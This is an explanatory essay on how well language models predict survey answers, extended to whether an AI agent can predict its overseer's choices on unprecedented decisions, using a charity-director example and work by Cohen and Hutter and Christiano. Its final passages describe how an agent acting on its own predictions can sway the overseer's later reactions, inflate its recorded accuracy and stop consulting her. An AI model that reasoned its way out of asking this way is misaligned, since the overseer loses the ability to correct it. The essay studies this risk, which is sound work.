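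Fine-tuning corrects the spread of answers more reliably. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on three opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 individual answers, the typical spread of the simulated answers came close to that of real people for all twelve pairings of model and survey. Training on fewer answers could do harm. One model started with nearly the right spread but lost more than half of it early in training on the General Social Survey.

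Fine-tuning may also have side effects. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on Pew questions got worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and suggests that training on answer letters disturbed how the model used those letters elsewhere.

A model that predicts answers well on tested questions may still fail on the next one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a researcher who wants to use simulated answers without correction must first show that the model's errors won't distort the result. Showing this requires the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

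### Asking people the question itself

Fresh answers to the target question are the most valuable kind. Bang and colleagues combine them with a prediction by treating the prediction as extra respondents. If *n* people give an average of *x*, and a model worth *r* respondents predicts *c*, the combined estimate is

(*n* × *x* + *r* × *c*) / (*n* + *r*)

An estimate that combines *n* real respondents with a prediction worth *r* respondents should be worth *n* + *r* respondents. To check this, the researchers chose the models' weights on six survey programs and tested them on a seventh. Adding the prediction made 5 real respondents worth 29, 20 worth 43, and 100 worth 123.

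Answers to other questions improve a prediction much less than answers to the question itself. When 100 people answered half of a weekly survey, their answers made Fable's predictions for the other half worth only 19 more respondents, whereas asking those 100 people the missing questions would have added 100. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and adding Fable's predictions was worth 81 respondents, while asking 100 people half the questions and predicting the rest was worth 72.

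Pooling the model's prediction with real answers is accurate on average but keeps part of the model's error on each question. With 20 respondents and a model as informative as 23 respondents, the model gets slightly more than half the weight. If the model is wrong by 20 points, the combined estimate will be off by about 11 points on average.

#### Removing the model's bias

Other methods use the human answers to measure the model's error and subtract it. The best known is prediction-powered inference, which needs a large file describing many people, such as census records, and a smaller random sample of people who answer the question.

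Suppose a model predicts an answer for each of 100,000 people in the file, and the predictions average 70 percent support for a policy. A pollster then interviews 500 of them. The model's predictions for those 500 average 69 percent, but only 52 percent actually support the policy. The predictions were 17 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate for the whole file is 70 − 17, or 53 percent.

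The model's 17-point bias cancels out because it was in both sets of predictions. Its predictions raise the estimate from 52 to 53 because they suggest that the 500 people happened to include slightly too few likely supporters.

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies this method to studies of human behavior. It treats people's answers as the standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations", and shows how to choose the number of each within a budget. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a related method for documents labeled by a language model. The researcher picks documents at random, with known probabilities, for experts to label, and uses the experts' labels to correct the rest.

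Egami and colleagues also show that highly accurate labels can still need correction. In a simulation, the uncorrected labels were right 90 percent of the time, but the resulting 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Errors that are rare overall can distort a comparison if they are concentrated in one group.

#### How much the model adds after correction

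The correction guarantees little or no bias, but it may not add much precision. If a model's predictions account for a share R² of the variation between people, a sample of *n* becomes about as precise as one of *n*/(1 − R²). With an R² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews are about as precise as 1,111 would be without the predictions.

In practice, language models have added little to real survey answers. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tested predictions for 83 opinion and health questions from two large American surveys, drawing on more than three million Census Bureau records. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3 percent on average, while ordinary statistical models trained on real answers to the same questions increased it by about 7 to 12 percent.

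Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning and correction together in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They used models trained on SubPOP to predict Americans' average daily calorie intake and average answers to two Pew questions. Without correction, the estimates were off by 181, 45 and 33 percent of the true averages. After correction with 100 human answers, the errors were 3 to 4 percent.

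Nearly all of that improvement came from the 100 people's answers. Those answers alone would have given an unbiased estimate, and the SubPOP predictions increased the effective sample size by less than 2 percent on each question. The largest increase from any method was 14 percent, for calorie intake. When the researchers had 1,000 human answers to work with, the error was smallest if they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

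A language model can predict answers to a new question before anyone has answered it, whereas a statistical model needs real answers to learn from. For people's ratings of their own health, Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a statistical model trained on nearly 1,000 real answers. But people have usually thought about their own health, and researchers have asked about it for decades. On a question without that history, the language model's advantage could be much smaller, and measuring it requires collecting some answers.

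## Could an AI system predict its overseer's answer to a question nobody has considered?

An AI system that acts for someone will eventually face a decision that person has never discussed. For example, a system that manages a charity's files might find old recordings of interviews with refugees. Maria, the director, has never said whether the charity should keep such recordings, delete them or return them to the interviewees. The system can ask her and wait, or predict her answer and act on it.

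### An agent that asks when unsure

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human. The agent tries to earn rewards but doesn't know how the world works, so it considers many world-models, each describing what would follow from every action. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns.

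The agent is deliberately pessimistic, and it chooses a plan in three steps:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent.
2. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under each of these models and notes the lowest.
3. It chooses the plan whose lowest figure is highest.

In this invented example, rewards range from 0 to 1. Two models have a combined probability of 96 percent, so the agent ignores the other models.

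| Plan | Reward under model A (80% probable) | Reward under model B (16% probable) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Usual plan | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new plan has the higher average reward, but the agent chooses the usual one because its worst case is better.

To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the reward that this mentor would earn. It also draws a random margin, and asks if the mentor's reward exceeds the worst-case reward of the agent's own best plan by more than that margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8 and the agent's worst case is 0.5, the agent asks when the margin is below 0.3, which happens 15 percent of the time if the margin is drawn evenly from 0 to 2. The agent also asks whenever its best plan has a worst-case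 reward of zero.

So the agent does predict its mentor, but only to judge whether asking is worthwhile. When it asks, the real mentor makes the choice.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance that their agent asks its mentor a question falls to zero over time, and that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. For example, chances of 1/*t* and 1/√*t* at step *t* both fall to zero, but over a million steps the first would produce about 14 questions and the second about 2,000.

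An agent can stop asking its mentor without having learned to predict the mentor's choices. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads always earns twice as much as tails. The agent can't predict the flips, but it no longer needs to once it has learned to favor heads.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For a very broad class of such events, one of the agent's world-models matches the real world except that all rewards stop forever once the event occurs. Experience can't rule this model out while the event hasn't happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent avoids the plan or asks. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

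(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability the agent first gave to the true world-model, and *c* is the probability of the no-more-rewards model divided by *w*. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, keeping this chance below 1 percent takes a β of 0.9999999. A β of 95 percent would guarantee nothing. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while at the start raises *w* and makes the requirement less extreme.

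The result assumes that the true world and the true mentor are both among the agent's models, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The result also depends on having a real mentor. The mentor can still choose to cause an unprecedented event, which is acceptable if people trust the mentor's judgment. If the system instead acts on a prediction of what the mentor would choose, it can cause such an event itself, after little chance to test its predictions in that kind of situation.

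### From asking to predicting

Cohen and Hutter's agent can question its overseer without penalty. But in practice, questions take up the overseer's time, and some decisions can't wait for an answer. A system that could predict the overseer's answers would avoid both problems.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar idea, the approval-directed agent, in the mid-2010s. His essay *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection". Nobody has to give the agent a goal in advance. In an unforeseen situation, it does whatever it expects the operator to rate most highly.

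Christiano doubts that predicting approval will be a serious obstacle. He expects a capable AI to do this well, and he points out that even a weak one could learn that people disapprove of actions that take control away from them. He thinks simple misunderstandings would make the agent useless rather than hostile.

He also treats asking as an action that the overseer can approve of. The charity's system doesn't have to predict what Maria thinks about the recordings if it can predict that she would want to be asked. That is probably easier to predict, because she may have reacted to other surprises before, even if none involved recordings.

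The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes that its overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent will cross, because crossing is 99 percent likely to be the best action. If the overseer instead rates crossing a safe bridge 1, a collapse 0 and a detour 0.995, the agent will take the detour, because crossing has an expected rating of only 0.99.

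### What the survey evidence implies

The survey studies didn't test AI systems that act for an overseer, so applying them here takes several inferences, some better supported than others.

Morris and colleagues found that simulated respondents' average accuracy comes mostly from familiar questions, and Bang and colleagues traced much of the error to a small number of questions.

An assistant's record with its overseer would probably look similar. Most decisions in a job are routine, so a system that predicts its overseer's answers correctly 90 percent of the time may have shown only that it can predict the routine ones.

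It is less certain that the errors would fall on new questions in particular. They didn't in the Baltimore survey, where people's earlier answers probably covered related subjects. Maria's system might do well on the recordings if she has written about consent forms or deleting donors' data. If nothing in her files is closely related, the zoning and customer service questions are a better guide, and the models did badly on those.

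The least certain inference is that Maria may have no answer to predict. It is plausible because people do meet questions they have never thought about, but none of the survey studies established which respondents were new to the questions they were asked.

### Unknown answers and missing answers

Maria may have believed for years that nobody should keep recordings of vulnerable people without asking them again. Even if she has never told the system this, she already has an answer, and she would give the same one today or next week, however the question is worded. More information about her would improve the system's prediction.

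Alternatively, she may never have thought about it. She would sincerely say yes if the system asked whether it may delete some old files that nobody uses, but no if it asked whether to destroy the only record of what these people went through. Even perfect predictions of both replies wouldn't show what she wants, and the system would effectively decide the matter itself by choosing which question to imagine asking.

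If the system gives "delete" a 50 percent chance, that probability doesn't show whether Maria has a firm view that the system can't detect or no view at all. Reading ten years of her email could reveal her view only if she has one.

A possible solution, suggested by Christiano's phrase "upon reflection", is to predict what Maria would conclude after, say, a few hours of thought instead of what she thinks now. But her conclusion might depend on which considerations she came across first, and Christiano worries that very long reflection could change a person's priorities. Surveys provide little evidence about this kind of prediction, since respondents usually answer within seconds.

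If Maria doesn't already have a view to report, asking her also prompts her to start thinking about the question, and she may want to talk to the staff who made the recordings. This takes longer, but it produces a considered decision.

### The cost of judging all questions together

Suppose Maria's system faces 100 decisions, of which 90 are familiar and 10 are new. It predicts her answer correctly on 96 percent of the familiar ones and 36 percent of the new ones, which is close to chance with three options. Overall it is right 90 percent of the time (86.4 + 3.6 = 90). On the scale Maria uses to compare harm with lost time, a wrong prediction counts as a loss of 50 and a question to her counts as a loss of 6.

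| Decisions | Chance of error | Expected loss from predicting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 together | 10% | 5 | 6 | Predict |
| 90 familiar | 4% | 2 | 6 | Predict |
| 10 new | 64% | 32 | 6 | Ask |

A system that uses only its overall accuracy to decide whether to ask will never ask, because its expected loss is 5 per decision without asking and 6 with asking. Over the 100 decisions it will lose 500, compared with 600 if it always asked. If it asked only about the new decisions, it would lose 240, with 180 from errors on the familiar ones and 60 from questions.

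The system should ask whenever the chance of error is above 6/50, or 12 percent. If deleting the wrong file would mean a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.6 percent, and the system should ask even about familiar decisions of that kind. Maria may also take longer to answer questions about new decisions, but asking is still worthwhile unless the loss from asking exceeds 32.

The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the system can tell which decisions are new, though it doesn't need to do so perfectly. Referring a new decision to Maria reduces the loss by 26 on average, and referring a familiar one adds 4. If the system spots only half of the new decisions and also asks about five familiar ones, the total loss is 390, well below 500. Even a poor warning signal would therefore help, as long as it flags new decisions noticeably more often than familiar ones, which in this example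 means at about 1.4 times the rate.

### Can a model recognize the cases it will get wrong?

Comparing a prediction with a second model's, or asking the same model again, does not reliably reveal errors. Two models usually give the same answer even when both are wrong, and a single model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, attach a margin of error to simulated results. Their method has to solve the problem that researchers can make an ordinary margin of error as small as they like by generating more simulated answers. Suppose that 40 percent of real people support a policy, but 60 percent of the model's simulated people do. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 57 to 63 percent and excludes the true figure, while with 20 answers it runs from about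 39 to 81 percent and includes it.

The researchers choose the number of simulated answers by testing the model on other questions whose real results they know. They find the largest number at which the intervals still contain the real results often enough, then use that number for the new question. They prove that this works for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets wide intervals. With 100 test questions, the proof guarantees that an interval meant to contain the real result 95 percent of the time will do so at least 88 percent of the time.

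This guarantee holds on average across questions. It assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the test questions, and an unprecedented question may not. Even within the pool, the errors can all fall on one kind of question. If the intervals from Maria's system were right on all 90 familiar decisions and wrong on all 10 new ones, they would still meet a 90 percent guarantee.

Maria's system needs a warning about a particular question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) come closer to providing one in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*. They wanted to decide, before anyone had answered a survey, how many people should answer each question. For each question in an archive of past surveys, they calculated how much uncertainty remained after the best use of the language model's predictions. They then trained a statistical model to predict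 this "rectification difficulty" from the wording of the question and its answer options.

For unseen questions, the predicted and actual difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.73 on 68 questions from *Twin-2K-500* and 0.48 on 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The researchers then assigned respondents to each question in proportion to the square root of its difficulty, so a question four times as difficult got twice as many. Combining this allocation with the model's predictions reduced the mean squared error by 11.4 percent on the first survey and 10.5 percent on the second, compared with an ordinary survey of the same size.

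These results don't show that the method can identify when a model will be wrong. Suppose that 97 percent of people would answer "yes" and the model predicts "no" for everyone. The model is wrong about nearly everybody, but the question counts as easy because people barely differ and a few real answers would correct the mistake. The difficulty score probably reflects mostly how much people disagree. When every question got the same number of respondents, the model's predictions reduced the error by only 3.6 and 1.5 percent, so they can't have removed much of the uncertainty. An overseer is one person, so a forecast of how much people will disagree is of little use.

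Gong and colleagues' attempt to predict GPT-4o-mini's error directly is more relevant, and it partly succeeded. All of these methods, however, need real answers to similar questions. A system could collect them by having its overseer review a random sample of its decisions, which Christiano includes in a later version of his proposal. But if Maria reviewed 5 percent of 1,000 decisions, only about five of the 50 she saw would be new cases. The system would get a fair idea of its overall accuracy but very little evidence about the new cases.

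A simpler signal is how closely a question resembles ones the overseer has already answered. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with methods that use only how similar questions are in meaning, and the language models didn't always do better. If similarity accounts for much of the accuracy, a system could treat low similarity as a reason to ask the overseer. But similar wording can mislead, as it did in Baltimore. A question about recordings could resemble one about old invoices but raise different concerns.

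### Predicting reactions to newly written statements

In work known as virtual democracy, computer scientists train models on people's ethical preferences, for example about how to distribute donated food, and use the models' predictions to make later decisions. These models choose among a fixed set of options, but newer systems predict how people would react to statements that nobody has seen before.

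In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted to summarize many people's opinions in a few statements that represent everyone fairly. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion policy in their own words. The participants also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained their ratings. Half of the participants spent more than 26 minutes on the survey.

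To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings and gave GPT-4o everything else the person had written. The predicted rating was off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, GPT-4o's predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the two ratings were of the same statement by different people, the order was still right 83.3 percent of the time, so GPT-4o wasn't just predicting which statements were popular.

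The researchers then had GPT-4o write new statements and used the predicted ratings to choose five. They divided a second sample of 100 people equally among these statements, and 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

This is good evidence that a model can predict how a person will react to new text when it has that person's own account of their views. But the participants had just spent half an hour writing about abortion, one of the most familiar subjects in American politics, so only the statements were new. The test is therefore closer to a case where Maria has a firm view about recordings and the system has to predict her reaction to a particular draft policy. It doesn't show whether the system could predict her answer about a subject she has never considered.

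The way the system chose its statements also creates a risk for approval-directed agents. The original 100 participants never saw the new statements, so the process relied on predicted ratings. Choosing the option with the highest predicted rating tends to select options that the model has overrated. If ten options would all actually be rated 4, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest prediction will be about 5.5 on average. This gap grows with the number of actions an agent considers, unless the agent corrects for it.

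*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends an earlier proof of fair representation, which assumed perfect predictions, to predictions with errors. The new proof assumes that every predicted rating is within some distance of the true one, and its guarantee weakens gradually as that distance grows. The team's system, PROSE, did better than four simpler methods on user satisfaction and fair representation in four tests, which used drug reviews and an online discussion about improving a city. The drug reviewers had written their reviews long before the tests, so their satisfaction with the summaries was presumably predicted too.

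The proof depends on the largest error, but experimenters usually report the average. With an average error of 0.93 points, a few errors could still be as large as 4 or 5, and the guarantee would have to allow for those.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, is designed to find one statement that a whole group can accept. A fine-tuned language model writes candidate statements, other models trained on people's ratings predict how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Fish and colleagues report that participants preferred the resulting statements to ones written by human mediators. Participants could prefer a statement even if the system predicted some of their rankings wrongly, so this result doesn't measure how accurate the predictions were. The design is still instructive for Maria's system because the predictions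 only determined what people read, and people then judged it themselves.

### How an overseer differs from a survey respondent

Survey respondents are strangers who answer quickly and rarely explain themselves, whereas an overseer may work with a system for years and leave thousands of decisions, messages and corrections. Even a two-hour interview improved predictions in Park and colleagues' study. A long working relationship could reveal more, and much of that information would concern the decisions the system has to make.

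Reasons may be the most valuable part of such a record. If Maria once refused to publish a photograph because the people in it couldn't be contacted, the refusal alone would help the system predict her answers about photographs, but her reason also applies to the recordings. The abortion study's prompts included people's explanations of their ratings, which may have made its predictions more accurate.

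Overseers also answer some questions more than once, and an earlier answer to the same question is a better guide than a model's prediction. Bang and colleagues looked at 44 questions that a weekly poll asked again within five weeks. The earlier result was as accurate as a sample of 286 respondents, while the models' predictions were only as accurate as samples of 18 to 86. For recurring decisions, a system may need only a record of past answers, but no such record exists for a question that nobody has considered.

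Stronger models should make fewer mistakes. On the older surveys that Bang and colleagues used, the best model's typical error was roughly 45 percent smaller than that of the open models, so the survey evidence may underestimate how accurate future systems will be. But a stronger model can only get better at predicting answers that exist. If Maria hasn't decided, a prediction of her first reaction is not a decision, although a stronger model may make that prediction more accurate.

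The consequences of an error differ too. In a poll, errors about individuals partly cancel out, but if the system deletes recordings that Maria would have kept, ten correct decisions about invoices don't restore them. Bang and colleagues advise pollsters to keep full human samples for single high-stakes questions, and the equivalent for a system with one overseer is to ask that person.

Acting on a prediction can also change the answer the system later receives. If Maria learns that the recordings are gone, she may decide it was probably for the best, particularly if she had no firm view before. The default effect would make this more likely. The system would then record its prediction as correct, even if she would have said "keep" the day before.

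This could undermine the ask-or-predict calculation. Suppose the system predicts Maria's answer in 100 new cases and is wrong in 64, but she later objects to only 10 of those. The system will record an error rate of 10 percent and an expected loss of 5 per decision, which is less than the loss of 6 from asking her. By that calculation, it no longer needs to ask her about new cases, even though its predictions haven't improved.
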